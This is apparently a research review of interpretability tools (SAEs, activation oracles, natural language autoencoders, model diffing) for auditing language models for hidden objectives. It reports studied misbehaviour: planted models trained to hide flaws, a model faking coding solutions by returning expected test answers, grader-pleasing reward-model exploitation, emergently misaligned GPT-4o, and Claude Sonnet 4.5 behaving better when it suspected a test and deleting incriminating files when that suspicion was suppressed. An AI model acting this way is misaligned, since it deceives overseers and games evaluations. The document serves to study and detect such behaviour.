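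The performance of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on the training method. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall score was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. The gap may arise because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour writes another one when asked to continue raw text. On the hardest group, trained with transcripts and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

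### A case where the SAE helped

One behaviour makes the model sceptical of AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. When this behaviour was planted with documents and SFT, an agent with only chat found it in 1 of 16 runs, while an agent that also had the SAE found it in 8. The SAE returned latents about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model on AI policy until the bias showed.

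This is close to the job that people hope SAEs can do, since nobody told the agent to look at regulation. But the agent succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 runs with the activation oracle and 15 each with scaffolded text completion and scaffolded prefilling. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop and tune their tools, so the SAE might do less well on a model they hadn't used.

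Scaffolded user persona sampling was similarly successful on the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried users from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 of 16 on the transcript version. Both versions had been trained with SFT not to confess. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

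### Why useful evidence often goes to waste

Some tools produced good clues without raising the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

The agent often leaves a tool unused or uses it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding avoids this problem by doing the work automatically, which is probably why the same three techniques did not help without it.

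Noisy tools also distract the agent. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent used its budget following up. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but its success with a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often.

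The third difficulty is getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE found latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions. Despite this fairly direct hint, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for faked solutions. Agents had the same trouble with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agents took it for sycophancy.

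A more capable agent might avoid all three problems, so AuditBench may understate what its tools could do in 2026. That would apply to the black-box tools as well, so Haiku 4.5's weakness is little reason to think that SAEs would overtake them.

### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation in plain language, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a list of latents. Its training examples come from conversations in which the answer is known. For example, a prompt might tell a model to steer the conversation towards quantum physics. The oracle receives an activation from later in the conversation, without the prompt, and learns to describe what the model is trying to do.

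Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of this kind and found two problems. Simple changes to a question's wording moved the oracles' scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident wrong answers, which the question itself could prompt. If an auditor asks whether a model has a secret loyalty, the oracle can produce a plausible loyalty whether or not the activation contains one. Training on a single narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

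A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids leading questions because it isn't asked any. Its text-writing model produces a few short paragraphs from an activation, its rebuilding model reverses the step, and both start as copies of the model under study. The training goes as follows:

1. **Warm start.** The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and lists the four or five things a model would most need to keep in mind to predict what comes next. The text-writing model learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the rebuilding model learns to produce the activation from the summary.
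2. **Describe.** The text-writing model then receives new activations, with no summaries, and writes several descriptions of each.
3. **Rebuild.** The rebuilding model turns every description back into an activation.
4. **Reward.** Reinforcement learning makes the text-writing model more likely to produce the descriptions that led to close reconstructions. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from its starting style.
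5. **Correct.** The rebuilding model takes an ordinary training step to reduce its own error on the same descriptions.

If $z$ is a description of the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and $R(z)$ is the activation rebuilt from it, the reward is in essence

$$r(\mathbf{x}, z) = -\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(z) \rVert_2^2.$$

This is the same reconstruction error that SAEs minimise, except that the reconstruction uses a page of text instead of a list of latents. The warm start alone explains around 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%.

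The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. With the warm start, the two models do not seem to develop a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

The reward may not favour true descriptions over false ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one NLA a warm start on implausible claims. By the end of training it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard NLA. During reinforcement learning, the plausibility of its claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% on their measure, while the standard NLA's fell from 21% to 7.6%. A good reconstruction score is therefore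 weak evidence that a description is accurate, and NLA text is probably convincing partly because of the summaries the NLA learned from.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the same grader-pleasing model that humans had audited in Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They built the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked knowledge of the original auditing game. To win, the agent's report had to show that the model knows its odd habits exploit documented biases in reward models, rather than only list the habits.

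The researchers trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text, without the invented documents that had planted the objective. In the hardest condition, the agent could not search the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in this condition the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found text describing this as a known reward model bias.

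At a success rate of 12%, most audits still fail. Ten independent runs would include at least one success about 72% of the time, compared with at most 26% without the NLA. However, someone would have to pick the right report out of the ten.

The benefit also depended on what else the agent had access to. The NLA again raised the success rate when the agent could search all of the training data. When the agent could search only the part that contained the invented documents, a search for "reward model" turned up the answer almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA helped the agent connect the odd habits to a single cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found in any setup.

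Some choices made the test easier than a real audit. The researchers applied the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same model had found a latent for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use, and might have to train several NLAs. The researchers also changed the marking rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but the results can't be compared with the 13% that Anthropic's earlier agent achieved.

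### Confabulated details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. One NLA, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the passage did not mention. An auditor can catch this kind of error by checking the passage, but false claims about what the model was thinking are far harder to catch because there is nothing to check them against.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the checkable claims to work out which kinds of claims to trust. Broad claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use as a test of any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

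In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B as usual, then added 50 steps in which a language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied this reward from the start of training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims about the text, so it may not make claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

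Bazzani and Mossing's tests give another reason to distrust reconstruction error. All scores improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLA got worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the NLA may replace information useful to an auditor with details that are more helpful for reconstructing the activation. NLAs seem to need the same practical tests as SAEs.

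One of these tests measured whether an NLA can reveal things that a model has picked up but can't report. Qwen3-8B had to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age, or a book's period. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. For facts present in the text, an overseer with access to a stronger model would do better to have that model read the text.

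### Why the NLA succeeded where the SAE did not

In the audit without training data, the SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model bias. SAEs tend to miss concepts that are rare or absent in their training text, which would explain both this gap and why the earlier agents at Anthropic needed an SAE trained on the invented documents.

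The NLA's own training did not include those documents, but it started as a copy of the suspect model, which had been trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training draws out this knowledge. If so, some of the text may come from knowledge stored in the text-writing model's weights rather than from the activation it is given. One test would be to feed activations from the original Haiku 3.5 to the same NLA. If it still wrote about reward models, the activations would not be the source. This might not matter to an auditor, who would learn the secret either way, but it would make the NLA more like user persona sampling than a reading of the model's state.

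Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence that the activations themselves can contain a secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to hide a secret word, and an NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. But a secret word is simpler than an objective, and this method needs a copy of the model from before it was trained to hide the word.

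The form of the output probably matters as well. An SAE can report only the entries in its dictionary, and someone then has to work out what a group of them means together. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of active latents, many of them about syntax or particular words. An NLA can write "known reward model bias" in one phrase, which leaves the agent with less to infer. But the language model that writes the phrase can also infer things that the activation does not contain, while an SAE's latents are a simple calculation on the activation.

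### Whether planted flaws are too easy to read

The tests of secret-keeping models showed that narrow training can leave an unusually strong trace in a model's activations. A real flaw might arise gradually from data spread through a much larger training run, so tools that find planted flaws could miss it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily tools can find a planted habit. They trained small models, of about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that all the versions showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles and other tools still varied widely between versions, and the training methods that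 made a habit easy to find differed from one habit to another.

The most realistic method altered part of the preference data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. It usually produced one of the two hardest versions for oracles and steering. Habits were also hard to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's replies. Oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. Diluting the training examples with an equal amount of unrelated text was easier, but it did not reliably make a habit harder to find. In eight comparisons using oracles, success fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

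SAEs gave so little valid signal in this study that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The other tools did best when they could compare a model with its original version. A developer often has an earlier version of a model, but that version may already have the flaw.

Careless training can also make a flaw harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined published test models and found that many had lost some of their general ability. The models in one set had learned to answer only yes or no and could no longer explain their decisions, which made them unrealistically hard to audit by asking questions. When these models were retrained more gently, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most ability.

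Wang and colleagues also trained models to make medical decisions biased by a patient's race, age or gender, and had an agent audit 163 of them. The agent could always question the model and read its reasoning. On the race models, an SAE, honesty steering and a refined version of the logit lens all improved the audit. On the age models, honesty steering made it worse. They labelled the SAE's latents using clinical texts, which may have helped it more than general labels would have. Audits of models closer to the original uncovered more of the race bias but less of the gender bias, so greater realism does not consistently help or hurt white-box tools.

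The most direct test would use flaws that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* collects unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and tests what causes them by editing the prompt and running the model 30 times. In one example, misleading parameter names cause a model to make a coding mistake. An agent reads the original transcript and predicts whether an edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. Access to an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle did not improve its predictions, although the researchers chose these tools because they had helped in games with planted flaws.

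That is a bad sign for the tools, but the task also differed from an auditor's usual one. The agent already knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause, while an auditor usually has to find the behaviour first. The tools' output tended to mention both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Most of the behaviours were also simple mistakes, and a model may represent something like an attempt to fool a grader more distinctly than it represents a mistake.

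Black-box tools can also benefit from artificial training. Scaffolded text completion's lead on AuditBench came from models trained on thousands of documents about their own flaws, and real models may never have seen such a description. No tool added more than about two points when the flaws were planted with transcripts and KTO. If real flaws are more like those, neither kind of tool has yet shown much advantage over just talking to the model.

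## Finding patterns nobody has named in models and data

In AuditBench, the agent searches for a behaviour that is known to have been planted in its model, but an overseer who searches a model's conversations or training data for anything unexpected doesn't know how many patterns there are, or whether there are any. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best suited to this open-ended search, and that their poor results in probing and steering are little evidence of how well they work for it.

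Peng and colleagues attribute those poor results to the tasks. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation, so an SAE probe is at a disadvantage. In steering, the main alternative to an SAE is a prompt, which developers train chat models to follow. Neither disadvantage matters much when the goal is to list candidate concepts.

A dictionary provides such a list, short enough to search but still precise. In an Anthropic study of how a model writes rhyming couplets, a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended in that word. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, which a latent for animals in general would not have revealed. The researchers then confirmed the planning by intervening on the model.

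Errors also matter less in discovery. Once a researcher has used a latent to identify a concept, they can label data for the concept directly and stop using the SAE. For example, if a latent for surprise is inactive on half of the headlines that express surprise, a researcher could still use it to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, then test that hypothesis with better labels. If a monitor missed half of all cyberattacks, no later step would correct the error.

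The weakest premise is that other methods are worse at producing the list of candidate patterns. Peng and colleagues support it mainly with two examples. One, the rhyming study, doesn't show whether another method would have found the same thing. The other is a comparison by the same five researchers. Direct checks can remove false leads, but they can't recover a pattern for which the dictionary has no latent.

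### Hypotheses from a collection of texts

The five researchers made their comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, where Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called HypotheSAEs. It starts with a set of texts that each have an outcome, such as headlines and the clicks they attracted, and looks for concepts that predict the outcome:

1. **Embed the texts.** An embedding model turns each text into a single vector of 1,536 numbers.
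2. **Fit an SAE.** The researchers train an SAE on these vectors, so its latents tend to represent themes in this particular collection.
3. **Select latents.** A regression predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most of their weights to zero.
4. **Describe them.** GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate a latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this several times, and the researchers keep the description that best separates further texts.
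5. **Check the descriptions.** A language model labels held-out texts for each described concept, and the researchers test whether those labels predict the outcome.

The regression in the third step is called the Lasso. If $Z$ holds the activity of every latent on each of $N$ texts and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the outcomes, it finds the weights $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert \mathbf{y} - Z\boldsymbol{\beta} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \boldsymbol{\beta} \rVert_1.$$

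Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents with nonzero weights, so the researchers adjust it to get the number of hypotheses they want. This step uses the outcome labels, but nobody has to name a concept in advance.

A poor description could lose a pattern that the latent had captured. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a feature and texts that don't. Movva and colleagues prove that

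$$S_{\text{description}} \geq S_{\text{latent}} - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(q_{\text{description}},\, q_{\text{latent}})}.$$

Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent's activity, and each $q$ is the share of texts without the feature. Suppose a latent has a difference of 0.30, its description scores 0.9 on both measures, and each feature appears in 5% of texts. The description's difference is then at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.19. If both scores are only 0.6, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees a positive difference.

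The researchers tested the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of the 60 hypotheses it generated, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Some findings are unsurprising. For example, people who plan to return to a restaurant rate it highly. But on two of the datasets, the method also found relationships that earlier detailed analyses had missed.

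Some of the rival methods prompt a language model to propose hypotheses from a few labelled examples at a time. These methods would probably do better today, because language models can process and reason about much more text than in early 2025. The SAE's advantage in compute may last longer. It computes every latent for a text in one pass, while a language model needs a separate call to check each concept in each text. Checking 1,000 concepts in 200,000 reviews would take 200 million calls.

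An overseer could use the same method with a different outcome, such as whether a user reported an answer as harmful. But a concept can predict an outcome without explaining it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of national parks, which predict a US politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states. Similarly, if lawyers report more answers than other users, legal vocabulary will predict reports even if it has nothing to do with the harm.

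Their main remedy is to compare texts only within groups. If text $i$ belongs to group $g$, they subtract the group's average from both the latent's activity and the outcome:

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i - \bar{z}_g, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}_g.$$

Xu and colleagues then use the Lasso to find what separates the lawyers who reported an answer from those who didn't. They also give rare groups extra weight so that larger groups don't dominate the result.

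To test this, they built pairs of collections of congressional bill summaries that differed in known ways, and asked each method to find the three differences that concerned social policy. The table gives the average F1 score as social-policy bills become rarer in one of the collections.

| Method | 50% social policy | 35% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told the relevant topics | 0.410 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
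| SAE with ordinary Lasso | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| SAE with comparison within groups and extra weight | 0.533 | 0.605 | 0.534 |
| Random baseline | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.228 |

The ordinary Lasso had no information about which differences the researchers wanted, so its low scores partly reflect the test's design. The language model had that information and still did much worse than the adjusted SAE, which is good evidence for using an SAE to search a large collection. But the adjustment works only if someone has thought of the right groups, so someone still has to name some things in advance. It also fails when a difference points in opposite directions in different groups. Xu and colleagues handle that case with a second method, which gives each latent a separate weight for each group.

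### A database in place of a dictionary

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether an SAE finds anything that searching ordinary text and its activations would not. They describe an SAE as a compressed database of activations and build an uncompressed one as an alternative. Their database holds 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents and stores each activation with the text around its token.

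An agent built on GPT-4o-mini then receives a new activation $\mathbf{a}$, without the text that produced it. It retrieves the most similar activations from the database and looks for a theme in the surrounding text. If several passages are about music, say, it averages their activations and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction $\mathbf{u}$. It removes that direction,

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u},$$

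and searches again with the remainder, which might now bring up passages about record charts. A theme counts as found if it disappears from the new results.

The researchers averaged the activations over each of 200 bill summaries and 200 Wikipedia passages, and had each method name five concepts in the average. Coverage measures how much of a passage's main content the five concepts capture together, and importance measures how central each one is. The agent's coverage was 1.9 times that of a Gemma Scope SAE and 1.6 times that of an activation oracle, and it also scored higher on importance. Excluding the first concept for each passage, 24% of the oracle's concepts on the bills and 31% on Wikipedia duplicated an earlier one.

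Several choices favoured the agent. The language model that judged concepts against the passage was told to give generic ones, such as "legal language", a low score, and SAE labels are often generic. The agent also won a second comparison, in which the judge used concepts written by human annotators, but the agent's instructions had included sample concepts in a similar style, such as "Law and Crime" and "Castles". The database also had too few legal texts at first, so the researchers added some before the final test on bills. They report no error bars. The SAE may also have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on the activations of single tokens, not on averages.

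An overseer who has the passage could also just ask a language model to read it. Activations matter more when the text doesn't contain the answer, as with the secret-word models of Cywiński and colleagues. On those models, the agent guessed the word or a closely related one 73% of the time with a single search, compared with 80% for the oracle and 51% for the SAE.

These results weaken the claim that SAEs have few rivals at listing unknown concepts, at least when examining one activation at a time. But the agent can take up to 25 steps per activation, so running it on 200,000 reviews could take 5 million steps. It seems better to use an SAE for a first pass over a large collection and the agent for a few suspicious cases.

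### Comparing two models by their answers

The methods for finding what predicts clicks can also find how two models differ, by predicting which model wrote an answer instead. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, do this without access to either model's activations. They run the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of the 65,536 latents in its SAE are active anywhere in each answer. The latents whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers become hypotheses about how the models differ.

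One hypothesis from the SAE was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. For example, when a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences in frequency than hypotheses from two methods based on language models, and those methods cost two to eight times as much.

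Jiang and colleagues also searched for pairs of latents that often occur together despite having unrelated labels. They mixed ten artificial texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian full of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the pairings, while a language model's success depended on the order of the texts. In the training data for Tulu 3, an open model, they found that maths prompts in a special format occurred together with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model had learned to write the phrase in response to such prompts.

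This is a real spurious correlation that nobody had planted, so it is one of the better examples of what an overseer might get from an SAE. Harmful behaviour may be harder to find this way, though. About 4,000 of the latents had no published label, possibly because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many of the harmful ones.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a better language-model method to repeat the comparison of models. For each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations, a language model lists the differences between two answers. The method then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The researchers also improved the SAE method by letting the reader model see the prompt as well as the answer.

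They replaced the earlier measure, the difference in frequency, with two separate ones. Frequency, $f$, is the share of held-out prompts on which a hypothesis applies, and accuracy, $a$, is the share of those on which it picks the right model. The old measure is roughly

$$f\,(2a - 1).$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An overseer would probably care much more about the first.

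In three comparisons of models, the language-model method and the SAE method had similar accuracy and frequency. Both found that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, though it did so on only 3.4% of prompts. Only the language-model method found that its answers had become shorter, averaging 68 tokens, down from 496. Both methods found that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The language-model method described this as organising information in tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

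The SAE's lead mostly disappeared against a stronger baseline, much as its lead over probes shrank when the probes could use the whole text. The SAE may still need less compute to compare many models, because the latents for each answer can be reused. It may also be better for small changes in wording or format.

### What fine-tuning leaves in the activations

Methods that read only answers can't find a change that the answers don't show. Anyone with both the original and the fine-tuned model can instead compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 random web texts and calculate the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

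$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_{j}(x_i) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in a middle layer. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and the method needs neither a dictionary nor labels.

The researchers interpret the difference in two main ways. They insert it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, to see which words it produces. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while that model writes. One of their test models had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The first method's top words for this model included "cat" and "kitty". With the second method, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a joke about cats.

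An agent built on GPT-5 used this information to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 test models. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic.

| Information available | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
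| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lead over the chat-only agent is large, but that agent was a fairly weak baseline. It could send at most 50 prompts, while Kempf and colleagues compared answers to 1,000 prompts. Their text-only method also found the harmful advice in a similar financial-advice model. The grading was also lenient. For the 20 models trained to believe false facts, the agent could get a 2 by naming the subject, such as baking, without finding anything false.

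Minder and colleagues warn that these traces, like those in the secret-keeping models, come largely from narrow training. When every training example is about one subject, the model can do slightly better in training by favouring that subject even on unrelated text. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text made the traces too faint for the agent to reach an average grade of 2. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A developer checking a real update might therefore find no trace of a harmful change. The method seems more useful for an outsider who suspects someone has fine-tuned an open model for a single purpose.

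### Scoring a search with no list of answers

The usual way to score open-ended discovery is to hide a known list of answers and see how many the tool recovers. Movva and colleagues do this in their artificial tests by pairing each hypothesis with the human-labelled topic it fits best and measuring how well the two agree. This makes methods easy to compare, but true patterns that the annotators overlooked don't count, and a tool can get a perfect score by finding only what people have already written down.

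Held-out prediction doesn't need such a list. If the hypothesis is that model A hedges more than model B, a judge who doesn't know which model wrote which answer can test it on new pairs of answers. This catches flukes in the original sample but not confounds, because mentions of national parks would predict a politician's party just as well in new speeches.

A hypothesis can also be true but useless, so researchers ask people or language models to rate how interesting it is. Kempf and colleagues average ratings from three language models, each told to assume that the hypothesis is true. A false hypothesis can therefore get a high rating, so the ratings are meaningful only for hypotheses that have passed a held-out check. Xu and colleagues asked experts in politics and teaching, who rated the hypotheses from the adjusted methods as more useful than those found only by the ordinary Lasso.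 Expert ratings are closer to what an overseer needs but slow to collect.

Some scores favour the method under test. Cho, Roh and Kim (*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, 2026) group a model's possible answers by their meaning and by the internal features behind them. Their method had the lowest combined error in 94% of settings, but it was the only method compared that was designed to minimise that error. They also used these groups to steer the model, which is a more independent test but still not an oversight task.

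Chance matches are already common when searching through single latents, and they are a bigger problem when searching through pairs, because 65,536 latents form about 2.1 billion pairs. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that hypotheses generated at large scale should be formally tested at the same scale. A simple control is to split one model's answers randomly into two halves and run the whole search on them, since any difference it reports between the halves is a false positive.

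Missed patterns are harder to count. Kempf and colleagues also compared the original Gemma with a version trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods found real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption. They still scored respectably on the hypotheses they did produce. The researchers later found that the assumption hardly ever showed in the answers to their prompts, so no method using only those answers could have detected it.

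The researchers knew about this miss because they knew what the training had been for. On an ordinary model, an overseer could estimate the number of misses by running two different methods and comparing their confirmed findings. If each method finds 20 true patterns and 10 are the same, the second method has found half of the first one's patterns. This suggests that it finds about half of all the patterns, so there are about 40 in total. Together the two methods have found 30, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because two methods that use the same answers tend to miss the same patterns.

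## Use on models before release and in production

Developers examining a model before release have no list of its actual problems to check their findings against. Investigators can sometimes confirm part of what a tool suggests, for example by finding faulty training data, but they can rarely confirm that they have found every problem.

### Persona latents behind emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used an SAE to study why training a model on bad examples in a narrow area makes it broadly malicious. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers had supplied the bad advice deliberately, but nobody had deliberately trained the model to be malicious in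 other areas or knew how it became so.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text, then searched it in three steps:

1. **Compare.** They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most.
2. **Steer.** They steered the original model with each latent to see whether it caused misaligned answers.
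3. **Interpret.** They read text that activated the ten latents with the strongest effects.

The strongest latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others concerned sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model picks up their other habits too.

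The steering results support this. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. An outside group later provided a kind of support that few SAE findings have. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models.

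The case provides less evidence about finding an unknown problem, because the researchers started with prompts that already brought out the bad behaviour. They also tried ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, so someone reading 100 descriptions might have noticed them. But the researchers needed the misalignment test to show which latents mattered.

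The toxic persona latent might also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. However, the model with 5% bad data may have been harmless, in which case the latent was detecting a risky dataset rather than a misaligned model. An alternative is to read a sample of the data. If 5% of it is bad, 50 random examples would include at least one bad one about 92% of the time, though a reader might not recognise subtly wrong medical advice.

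Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. Their report is useful because they tried both, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Casademunt and colleagues found directions for the same kind of misalignment with principal component analysis. Repairing the model didn't require an SAE either, since fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

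### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. In one set of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it wrote this every time and never misbehaved.

In its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic describes looking for this suspicion in the model's internal representations. Its researchers compared SAE latents at different points in training and found that one, for "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave. They suppressed this and related latents, along with directions they had made by contrasting pairs of sentences. In one pair, one sentence described the assistant as being tested and the other described it as talking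 with a user.

Suppression consistently made the model mention tests less often, but its effect on behaviour varied. On the tempting scenarios, misaligned actions rose from about zero to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios. On research sabotage, the first model's rate rose to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. Its rate stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes.

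In one scenario, the model could delete files that would incriminate it. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the testing direction, it deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it suspected a test, although the intervention might simply have impaired its reasoning. As a check, the researchers suppressed random latents with the same strength in a separate set of automated audits. The strongest effects of suppressing the test-related directions were clearly larger than those of suppressing random latents.

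The latents explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the activity of four test-related latents predicted which responses were misaligned. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Suppressing a latent can therefore have a strong effect even if the latent is a poor monitor.

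Anthropic's results indicate that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Even when this recognition was suppressed most effectively, the model behaved about as well as earlier Claude models or better. This is a weaker conclusion than the DeepMind post's, which is that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment and that interpretability fixed them.

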